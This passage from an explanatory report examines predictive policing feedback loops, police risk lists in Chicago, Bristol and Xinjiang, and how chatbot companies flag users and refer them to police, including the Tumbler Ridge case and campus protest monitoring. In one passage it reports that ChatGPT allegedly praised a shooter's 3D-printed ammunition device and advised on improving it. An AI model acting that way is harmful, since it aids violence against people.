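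Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If residents of A and B report crime at its true rate and those reports count too, the 60–40 imbalance gradually disappears. For the two Oakland neighbourhoods, where the true rates differ, the model's formula gives the one with more crime about 60% of patrols instead of 57%, a fairly small error. Burglary victims usually call the police but drug buyers do not, so the loop is most dangerous for offences like drug buying that police discover only by looking.

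Residents' reports are also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. In that simulation, the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes, whatever the true crime rate.

### Correcting for where the police looked

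The officer can correct the counts by weighting each discovery by one divided by the chance that he was there to make it. The table shows 1,000 days of patrols with equal crime in A and B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit on any day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Offences found | 60 | 40 |
| Weighted count | 60 / 0.6 = 100 | 40 / 0.4 = 100 |

The weighted counts are equal, as they should be. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. They keep each discovery in A with probability 0.4 and each one in B with probability 0.6, which leaves 24 of each on average. A police department could do this without changing its software, since the method only filters the data going in. In the researchers' simulations, patrols then settled near the correct shares.

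The correction fails if the officer never visits B, because there are no discoveries there to weight. If he goes there on 1% of days, a single discovery counts as 100, so the estimate is unstable. A department that wants to use the method must keep sending some patrols to places where it does not expect much crime.

The weighting also fails if officers behave differently in A and B. Suppose they write up conduct in A that they would ignore in B, and record 120 offences in A instead of 60. The weighted counts become 200 and 100, and A again looks twice as bad. The weighting allows for how often the police looked, but not for how suspicious they were. Ensign and colleagues concede that their remedy may not work when records do not follow the true crime rate. In another simulation that Semsar and colleagues describe, adding 10% more crimes to the records to imitate biased officers noticeably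 changed a model's estimates.

Finally, someone has to know how likely the police were to look. That probability is easy to work out when a computer assigns the patrols, but nobody can work it out when the police act on a neighbour's tip-off or a sergeant's hunch.

### What tests of crime maps found

The most influential evidence for the loop is a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016). In *To predict and serve?*, they fed Oakland's police records of drug crime into PredPol's published algorithm and compared its predictions with estimates of drug use based on public health surveys. According to The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, they found that the software would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

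Ensign and colleagues reused the same data. The neighbourhood with the most records had 609 drug incidents, and one they picked at random had 7. The estimated numbers of daily drug offences were 3.69 and 2.36. So the first had 87 times as many recorded incidents but only about 1.6 times as many estimated offences.

No police force acted on these predictions. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the researchers' summary published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), acknowledges that the comparison also assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. If dealers gathered on a few corners, police records would rightly be more concentrated than drug use. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the Oakland data were crime reports. The distinction matters less for drugs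 because few drug offences have a victim who calls the police.

PredPol's founders ran an experiment in Los Angeles in which the software chose the hot spots on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The racial make-up of arrests was about the same either way, which is good evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts. But the analysts may have relied on equally skewed records, and the experiment did not examine what happens after years of feedback.

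Semsar and colleagues used a simulation of Baltimore to compare predictive policing software with hot spots policing, an older method in which a department uses simpler statistics to find high-crime areas and sends officers there. Both methods produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster. The loops magnify whatever imbalance the records contain, so they do not always work against the same people. In some runs, they sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods.

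A system can also be too inaccurate to be much use. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. It left out the 129 places officers had visited, since a patrol might have deterred a crime there. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type in the right place during a shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, were correct.

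The software made about 80 predictions a day in Plainfield, which never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day, so most predictions could not have matched a recorded crime, though some may have matched unreported ones. We also can't tell from this mismatch whether the marked places were riskier than others, because a place can have ten times the usual risk and still have no crime on almost every shift. Nor is Plainfield evidence of the feedback loop, because its officials said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols.

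### Lists of people, for help or for suspicion

A list of people who need help also gives the police names they could use for enforcement. Defenders of risk lists argue that the police could use them to help, since someone who is likely to be shot might welcome a warning, a job or a way out of a gang. A mistaken offer would do little harm, as with a helpline banner.

Chicago's Strategic Subjects List began as a list of likely victims. Its first version, in March 2013, scored people by how often the police had arrested them with someone who was later murdered, or with an associate of such a person. Commanders received 426 names. Central command called them "persons of interest" and told commanders to tailor their response, but gave almost no guidance on how.

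*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list for the research organisation RAND. The police would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with links to murder victims. They weighted the group to resemble the people on the list in age, race, arrests and other respects, and adjusted for the remaining differences in risk.

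Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or murdered than the comparison group. Murders in Chicago fell, but they had started falling before the list existed. The police were more likely to have contact with people on the list and, after the adjustments, 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group, so its size is very uncertain.

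The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at the list for suspects. This is drift in use, because a score that predicted who would be a victim became a reason to investigate that person. Saunders and colleagues point out that this use may also have helped solve some crimes, and they found no sign that the list had caused more shootings.

Few people on the list received help. Only one of the 22 police districts had a formal programme, in which a commander and someone from a charity visited people to warn them and offer services. It covered fewer than 5% of the people on the list, so the evaluation cannot show whether a list that led to real help would save lives.

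The list was also a poor guide to individuals. Its 426 members were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average Chicagoan, yet they accounted for only three of the city's 405 murder victims that year. The developers later reported better results, with 29% of the top 400 people involved in gun violence over 18 months. But Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* reports that the list eventually grew to almost 400,000 people, about 290,000 of whom had scores that the police said would bring more scrutiny. Age was the most important factor in the score.

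The city council and police in Bristol, in south-west England, tried to use prediction to protect children. In 2016 the council and Avon and Somerset Police launched a shared database that now covers nearly half a million people. Wilding and Burgess describe in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* how a police data scientist used it to score children's risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children who had been sexually abused, and the model searched for similar children. Absence from school and mental health concerns raised a child's score. A second model, for criminal exploitation, used rent arrears and free school meals, which are signs of poverty.

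An independent review in 2023 found that the shared records were useful to child protection staff and could speed up their response. It called the risk scores the "weakest element" because they were inaccurate. The scores had got worse after the police stopped using the council's data and relied on their own records of victims and suspects. Staff said the system then missed vulnerable children. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models. The Bristol Cable (2026) reports that safeguarding staff in schools could see the scores through an app, and that police used the programs to identify potential predators as well as children at risk.

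The former head of the project says any harm was minimal because his staff never relied on the scores. Nobody can check this properly, because the reviewers could not find the models' source code or a list of their variables.

Avon and Somerset Police still use another model, in their Offender Management App. According to the force's latest data, 75% of the people it flags go on to offend, which is high precision for this kind of prediction, but it misses about two-thirds of the people who offend. The force says it regularly reviews its models and turns off those it no longer needs.

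Such systems are common in Britain. At least 33 police forces have used crime prediction, 32 for places and 11 for individuals, according to Amnesty International's *UK*, which summarises its 2025 report *Automated Racism*. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that the ministry has also worked on a system to predict who will commit murder, and that its own research found its existing tools rank Black offenders less accurately than white ones. One of those tools, OASys, scores prisoners' and probationers' risk of reoffending. Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* describes prisoners who could not get false information in their records corrected, which means the same error can affect repeated scores.

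Oversight is only now catching up with police use of AI. Cardoso's *Police use of AI* (2026), a post for the campaign group Liberty, cites a map of more than 70 AI tools in policing in England and Wales and asks the government to give its new body, Police.AI, the power to regulate them. A parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *New inquiry*, 2026).

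Using predictions to improve places may carry less risk than using them to list people, because an unneeded street light does much less harm than an unneeded police visit. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers' maps showed that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the maps to decide where to build, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. The Markup describes these projects but doesn't measure whether assaults fell.

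### Does the loop apply to dissent?

These studies concern race, poverty and place. None of them tested whether prediction targets people for their politics, so applying their findings to dissent requires an argument.

A and B in the urn model could equally be two protest movements. The feedback loop occurs only when harms mostly come to light because someone is looking, records of them direct later attention, and searches that find nothing go unrecorded. Drug policing meets these conditions, and protest policing often does too. Officers record obstruction, breaches of protest rules and scuffles with the police mainly because they are at the march. If a police force sends 60% of its officers to one movement's marches and 40% to another's, and the two movements are equally unruly, it will record more offences at the first movement's marches, which will then seem to deserve the extra officers.

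The argument applies only if the records are unbalanced to begin with, and the studies give no evidence that police databases generally over-represent dissenters. Whether they do surely varies between countries and decades. The loop should also be weak for bombings and murders, which people report regardless of who commits them. A system that learned only from completed attacks would be much safer for dissenters than one that learned from "signs of radicalisation", though it would have far fewer examples.

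A chatbot company can create the same feedback loop. Suppose its reviewers read only flagged conversations, and it trains the next classifier on the ones they confirm as dangerous. If the first classifier flags angry political messages too often, reviewers will find more dangerous people among angry political users than elsewhere, partly because they read more of those users' conversations. The company can weaken the loop by also keeping a record of the flags that reviewers reject. In the urn example, the officer found 60 offences in 600 visits to A and 40 in 400 visits to B, so a record of every visit would have shown him that both rates were 10%. Rejected flags still provide no information about dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

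The British case closest to dissent is John Pegram's. He leads a police accountability group in Bristol. In 2017 police arrested him at an anti-fascist protest for hitting an officer in the face. The officer conceded that it seemed to be an accident, but a court convicted Pegram of assault. In 2024, after he hired solicitors, the force confirmed that he was in its Offender Management App. The force later said that he had no risk score, because nobody had linked him to an offence in the past two years. The conviction could explain his entry, and there is no evidence that he was added because of his politics. But he still does not know what the app holds about him, so he cannot rule out a political reason.

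### When nonconformity is the signal

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. The rules of the police surveillance system there already treated nonconformity as suspicious, so no feedback loop was needed to make it look suspicious. The system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits, and flags people for the authorities to investigate.

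In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the platform's mobile app, whose code it had examined with the German security company Cure53. The app directed officials to look into people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided their neighbours, often avoided the front door, or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Using WhatsApp or software that hides a person's internet traffic also counted as suspicious. Officials who visited people under suspicion then entered more personal details about them into the app.

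According to leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, about 64%, to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. In 2020 Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the region. One woman was on it because of calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister.

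The app's code shows what officials looked for, but not how often each behaviour led to detention. The Chinese government dismissed the leaked documents as fabrications and describes its policies as a response to terrorism. Attackers did kill 31 people at a railway station in Kunming and 39 at a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, in 2014. But entering one's house by the back door is not a sign of planning such an attack.

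Correcting for where the police looked would not have helped these people, because the platform was wrong to treat behaviour such as using WhatsApp or avoiding neighbours as a sign of terrorism. Many of them really had done these things, so the platform's data on their behaviour could be accurate.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a recent attempt to plan a similar tool. A ChatGPT user probably connected to a Chinese government entity asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

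OpenAI banned the user. It says the user asked only for a proposal, not for help building the tool, and that it cannot confirm whether any Chinese authority has used such a system. Its report covers a small selection of accounts, so it doesn't show how common these requests are.

The proposal did not define "high-risk". If police used their records to decide who counted, a Uyghur whom officials had once investigated for using WhatsApp could have set off an alert by buying a train ticket. If officers then questioned him at the station, they would have had another entry for his file.

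## How chatbot companies detect distress and violence and call the police

Chatbot companies run their own systems and largely decide when to tell the police about a user, whereas the Xinjiang platform is run by the police. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their reporting rules since June 2025, when OpenAI banned the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack but didn't tell the police.

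### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI scans conversations using classifiers, models that reason about what a user wrote, and lists of blocked terms and known files. Reviewers then consider each flagged case and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. According to OpenAI's April 2026 account, reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If the company finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. Most bans for violence involve only the company and the user, who can appeal.

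OpenAI no longer requires a user to have mentioned a target, a means and a time before it refers them to the police. The old requirement helped protect people who were only angry. The man who wrote that someone should burn the ministry to the ground named a target and a means, but no time, and he didn't say he would do it himself. Under the looser criteria, whether the police hear about him depends much more on how a reviewer judges his mood.

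ChatGPT can also carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier remarks that may matter in a serious case, and ChatGPT uses them to answer more carefully. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in simulated high-risk cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. Context can also clear people of suspicion, so the notes might help the man who had pasted in a letter about his housing benefit. However, they scored only 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 4.93 for relevance, and OpenAI mentions no way for users to read or correct them. OpenAI describes the notes only as a guide for the chatbot's answers, so giving them to the staff who decide on referrals would be drift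 in use.

Under measures OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account after several such chats. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Software may struggle to tell a fixation from a persistent interest. A campaigner who spends a week compiling a list of police shootings keeps returning to the subject of violence, and she may be furious while she does it. Losing a chat does her little harm, since she can start another.

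According to the same announcement, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September. That is roughly one for every 6 million of its approximately 1.2 billion weekly users.

Anthropic publishes less about how it decides. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, compares Anthropic's privacy policy of January 2026 with the version in force since 8 July. The January policy allowed Anthropic to disclose personal data if it determined that this was necessary to protect someone's health and safety. Anthropic now needs only a "good-faith belief" that disclosure is "reasonably necessary" for one of several purposes, including preventing serious harm to a person or to property and addressing fraud or "other illegal activity".

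Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the new text clarifies when the company may share data, which is partly fair. The old version already allowed any disclosure that the law permitted, so Anthropic could report a dangerous user without waiting for a warrant. But the new version explicitly mentions illegal activity, and protesters who sit down on a railway line are usually breaking the law. There is no evidence that Anthropic has reported anyone for that. The policy only sets out what the company may do, and it has no threshold like OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". For government requests, Anthropic describes a narrower exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death.

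Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, slightly more than one for every ten appeals. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use of Claude from unsupported countries, so they are a poor measure of how well the company judges violence. Anthropic also discloses that it made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material, but it gives no number for referrals over violence.

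One of those referrals became public in October 2026. A woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) adds that she later mentioned getting a new gun. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff told reporters she had admitted using Claude like a "diary". Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that the story is based on the arrest report and that Anthropic had not confirmed it.

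A plan to shoot police officers is not dissent, and her new gun is a good reason to call the police. But people also use diaries to write about things they will never do, so a court will have to decide what she meant.

### What OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Her conversations involved gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, banned it and considered whether to tell the police. In its letter to the Canadian minister the following February, OpenAI said it had not referred the case because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the people now suing the company, two employees who reviewed the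 account thought she was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users did not detect. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

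News reports about the case mention no political motive, so nobody confused her with a dissenter. The shooting matters to dissenters because it affects when companies call the police.

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago" and would report Van Rootselaar's account if it discovered it today. If the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI should already have referred the account under its own rules, but it evidently did not go back and apply them. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer.

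Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said that OpenAI would now recheck the cases it had flagged and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* says that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. Rechecking old cases in late 2025 might have saved eight lives. It can also lead OpenAI to report conversations to the police that reviewers had already read and judged not to need a referral under the rules in force when the user wrote them.

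Families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia have filed 41 lawsuits in California, alleging that OpenAI should have warned the police. Lawyers announced thirty of them in early September 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said these resulted from OpenAI walking out of mediation, and he called the walkout disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California.

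On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues it had no duty to warn anyone, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the shooting, relies on a California rule that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. He says ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The analogy is also weak because a therapist sees a few dozen patients in person, while OpenAI would owe this duty to anyone whom any of its 1.2 billion users might threaten.

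The suits also concern what the chatbot replied. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and advised her on how to improve it. On 3 December the judge ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for the parts about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The logs may show whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable given what the reviewers could read. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). As of 5 December, no court has decided whether the company had a duty to warn.

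### Why companies will tend to report more people

OpenAI's failure to call the police led to those lawsuits, a summons to Ottawa and a letter in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry". A wrongful report would usually cause the company far less trouble. The user might never learn that the company had reported him. If he did, he would have to find a lawyer and prove what he had lost, which is difficult if two officers questioned him for an hour and left. The company could also point to a privacy policy that allows disclosures in good faith.

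The earlier formula for when to act, *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*), shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrongful report (*a*) would cost a company $1,000 and a missed attack (*b*) would cost it $100 million. The company would then save money by reporting anyone with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack. That threshold is 1,000 times lower than the 1% in the earlier example, where someone thought a missed attack was 99 times as bad as a needless police visit.

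Legislation can have the same effect. In Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre predicts that the Canadian bill's fines would lead companies to send the police doubtful cases to be safe. The Justice Centre is campaigning against the bill.

Companies also have reasons to limit their reports to police. Users may leave if they think a chatbot informs on them, reviewers cost money, and police who receive too many useless reports will stop reading them carefully. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, so it is probably far from reporting everyone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of violence. Still, the known changes to both companies' rules since June 2025 have made reporting easier.

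### If one user in a million is planning violence

The rates in this example are assumptions, because people outside OpenAI don't know how accurate its classifiers are and nobody knows how many users are planning violence. Suppose that one in a million of the 1.2 billion weekly users is planning an attack, that the classifier catches 99% of those people, and that in any week it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

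| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | 1,199,998,800 |
| Flagged | 1,188 | about 1,200,000 |
| Not flagged | 12 | about 1,198,800,000 |

The classifier misses only 12 people, but just about one in 1,000 of its flags is correct. If the false flags fell on random users each week, about 5% of all users would be falsely flagged at least once within a year.

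The company now has to find about 1,190 dangerous people among 1.2 million harmless ones. If each case takes five minutes to read, review takes 100,000 hours a week, which requires 2,500 full-time reviewers. They must also be extremely accurate. The next table assumes that reviewers confirm 95% of the real planners and shows how the result changes with how often they mistake harmless users for planners.

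| Harmless cases that reviewers wrongly confirm | Wrong reports a week | Correct reports a week | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120,000 | 1,129 | 1% |
| 1% | 12,000 | 1,129 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 1,129 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 120 | 1,129 | 90% |

Reviewers who judged 99% of harmless users correctly would still report more than ten innocent people to the police for every person actually planning violence. For nine in ten reports to be right, they could wrongly report someone in only about one of every 10,000 cases. That accuracy would be hard to reach in any job, and it is harder here because the classifier selects the harmless conversations that look most like threats.

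OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter come to about 15 a week, not thousands. OpenAI may set its thresholds much higher than in this example, in which case it would report far fewer harmless users but miss more planners. Or planners may be much rarer than one in a million. If one in a million is right and the same 1,200 people kept planning all quarter, 200 referrals would cover at most about a sixth of them.

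Suppose that 2% of users, or 24 million people, regularly write angry political messages, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them each week, compared with 0.1% of other users. It would wrongly flag 120,000 of them each week, about 9% of all false flags. If each week's flags fell at random within the group, about 23% of its members would be flagged at least once within a year. The overall false-positive rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.108%.

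Reviewers could reduce or increase this imbalance. If they wrongly confirmed 0.1% of harmless cases in each group, the police would receive 120 wrong reports a week about angry political users and 1,176 about others. If they were five times as likely to misjudge the angry political users, the police would receive 600 wrong reports a week about that group, which would be about a third of the total even though the group makes up 2% of users.

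A defender of the classifier could reply that angry political users may be more dangerous than others. If they were five times as likely to be planning violence, about one in 1,000 flags on them would be correct, the same rate as for everyone else. The rate would fall to one in 5,000 if they were no more dangerous than others. A company needs to measure how dangerous the group is before it can justify the extra flags. Even if the extra flags are justified, a harmless person in the group is still five times as likely as other harmless people to have a stranger read his conversations.

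### Telling an illness from an opinion

OpenAI also looks for psychosis, mania and suicidal intent. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 1.2 billion users, those shares would be 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week.

The estimates count people whose conversations matched the company's written descriptions of each problem. Mental health experts outside the company reviewed these descriptions. More than 170 clinicians supported the wider project, for example by writing ideal replies to users or rating different models' replies. They compared more than 1,800 replies and found that the new model gave 39–52% fewer undesirable ones than an older model. This is useful evidence about how ChatGPT answers people in distress, but it provides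 little evidence about whether the company identifies the right people, because OpenAI reported neither a false-positive rate nor a comparison between the users it counted and clinicians' diagnoses of them.

With a rare condition, errors can make up most of the count. Let *q* be the true share of users who are ill, *s* the share of them that a system catches, and *f* the share of healthy users whom it wrongly flags. The system then flags a share of users equal to

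*s* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*).

OpenAI's published figure of 0.07% doesn't show how many of the flagged users are healthy. Suppose the system catches 80% of ill users. If it also wrongly flags 0.01% of healthy users, then 0.075% of all users are ill, and about one in seven flagged users is healthy. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy users, then only 0.025% of all users are ill, and about five in seven flagged users are healthy.

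Delusions are harder to diagnose when the belief is political. Psychiatrists usually describe a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it and that other people from the same background don't share. A false belief isn't enough for a diagnosis, since millions of people believe false things about elections and vaccines. Clinicians therefore consider how a person holds the belief as well as what it is. They ask whether it appeared suddenly, whether the person sees himself at the centre of events, whether he can imagine being mistaken, and whether he has also stopped sleeping or begun to hear voices.

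OpenAI's published example is easy to distinguish from political dissent. A user writes that aircraft are hovering over his house and targeting him, and that "they" are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. Psychiatrists have long regarded thought insertion as a typical symptom of psychosis, and it isn't a political cause. In OpenAI's sample reply, ChatGPT kindly tells him that no outside force can control his thoughts, helps him calm down and suggests that he talk to a doctor or a friend.

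A different user might write, "They've been parked outside my flat since the march. They can see what I'm typing." He may be ill, or the police may really be watching him. A psychiatrist could phone his sister or see him again the following week, but a classifier has only his account. OpenAI's guides also cover less severe signs such as "isolated delusions". These are the hardest to judge because there are no other symptoms that could settle whether the person is ill. OpenAI does not explain how its guides distinguish them from unusual political beliefs.

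For now, a mistake of this kind usually does the user little harm. ChatGPT answers more gently or shows a helpline, and the company may alert a teenager's parent. OpenAI says it reports users to the police over danger to others, but it doesn't mention reporting them for delusions alone. Still, a man who really is under surveillance could come to harm if he believed the comforting answer and became careless. A record of apparent paranoia might also count against him later if he wrote something furious about the police and a reviewer had to decide whether he was dangerous.

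### Whether companies should call the police

After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she opened another account and the company lost track of her. The best argument for referring users to the police is that a company can close accounts but cannot visit a house or take away a gun. The Government of British Columbia wants consistent rules for AI companies across Canada, including clear thresholds for reporting credible risks. A clear threshold could also help dissenters if the government sets it high and users can read it.

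OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. In support, it links to two news reports, which Rijo describes. In one, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

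The tip may have saved a child's life. Nobody can be sure, because a plot the police interrupt looks much like a fantasy that would never have been acted on. The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not tell which ideas came from him and which from the chatbot. The other report concerns cyberstalking in Florida, a serious crime but not obviously a violent plot.

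Companies also miss people who need help. In *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, Chakarian describes one such failure, documented in a report published in October 2026. If a company used the same threshold for alerting parents and calling the police, raising it to avoid calling the police on angry adults could make the company miss more teenagers at risk of suicide. It can instead alert parents at a low threshold and call the police only at a high one.

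The law professor Michael Geist makes the civil liberties case in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He agrees that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her, but he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound procedure and followed it. He warns that any duty to report suspicious users would presumably extend to the companies that carry emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. He would rather require companies to publish their criteria for reporting users and the number they report.

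Neilson objects that when a company volunteers a conversation, the police receive private messages that they would otherwise need a warrant to read. OpenAI now seems to make referrals more often than governments ask it for the content of users' conversations. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, fewer than the referrals the company made in the next three months. Governments also made 620 requests for other data, so overall they request information more often than OpenAI volunteers it. The comparison is rough because one request may cover many users.

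Reporting users to the police can also lead to deaths. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may want to talk about them, and a chatbot could help by telling him to see a doctor. But if he expects to be reported, he may not tell anyone. Neither side has published evidence on how often this happens.

As of 5 December 2026, there is no documented case of a chatbot company wrongly reporting a dissenter to the police, so people who call referral a tool of political repression are describing something that could happen. In the Florida and Brazilian cases, the authorities allege plans to shoot or attack people, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that either person's politics led to the report.

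The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. According to the headline that Slashdot links to, the Florida conversation was at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August, while OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals from July to September. The public therefore knows about very few referrals, mostly those that ended in an arrest. A protester whom officers questioned and let go would not appear in court records, and the officers might not tell him who reported him. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing how many referrals were mistaken.

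## How safety monitoring is reused against protest

A company reports users to the police one at a time, but someone with access to a monitoring system can use it to follow an entire protest. The system's use can drift without any change to the classifier or its written definition if a new person searches it, someone adds words or names to its watch list, or the operator reads the results for a new purpose.

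### How an operator repurposes a system

Consider again the employer whose suicide-prevention tool ended up serving managers during a strike. It could have got there by small steps.

The software had to read staff messages every day to find people in crisis, so data on strikers were already available without anyone deciding to spy on them.

A new search was also very cheap. Suppose a company already pays $25,000 a year for the tool, and a manager paid $40 an hour needs ten minutes to search for the word "strike". The search costs about $7 of the manager's time, which nobody has to approve, even if the company would possibly never have approved $25,000 to monitor a strike.

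Someone had slashed a supervisor's tyres during the last strike, and the manager sincerely wanted to prevent another attack. He didn't know what words an attacker would use, so he read everything about the strike.

Finally, nobody recorded the change. The contract and privacy notice still mentioned only suicide prevention. The system may have logged the manager's search but not his reason for it.

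### Social Sentinel and the campus protests

Social Sentinel sold US colleges a service that scanned public social media posts for signs that someone might attempt suicide or attack others. Its co-founder Gary Margolis, a former university police chief, traced the idea to a briefing in the mid-2000s, before he had a product. At the briefing, a sergeant reported some thefts, a sexual assault and a planned protest, using information from sites such as Facebook.

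Pulitzer Center's *Tracked* (2022), an investigation by *The Dallas Morning News* and journalists at the University of California, Berkeley, found that at least 37 colleges had used the service since 2015, some of them to follow protests. Colleges could add their own search terms through a feature called Local+ and use geofencing to collect posts made inside a chosen area. In 2015 an employee told the police chief at North Carolina State University that he could upload a list of Twitter users to follow.

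The evidence is strongest for Kennesaw State University in Georgia. Before a US senator's town hall in 2017, a police analyst there entered information about demonstrators and protest groups into the tool and followed their posts for days. A colleague wrote her a briefing that singled out Indivisible, a liberal network, and repeated a conspiracy theory that the financier George Soros was paying the protesters. The briefing also identified Marisa Pyle, a 19-year-old activist who studied at another college and did not know about the monitoring. Emails show that the university's police also used the tool to monitor protests against President Trump's travel ban and against the university's former leader.

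Kennesaw State put its new purpose for Social Sentinel in writing in a 2017 job description, which required the analyst to monitor the service for "crime, civil unrest, protests". But students had little reason to read a job description for police staff.

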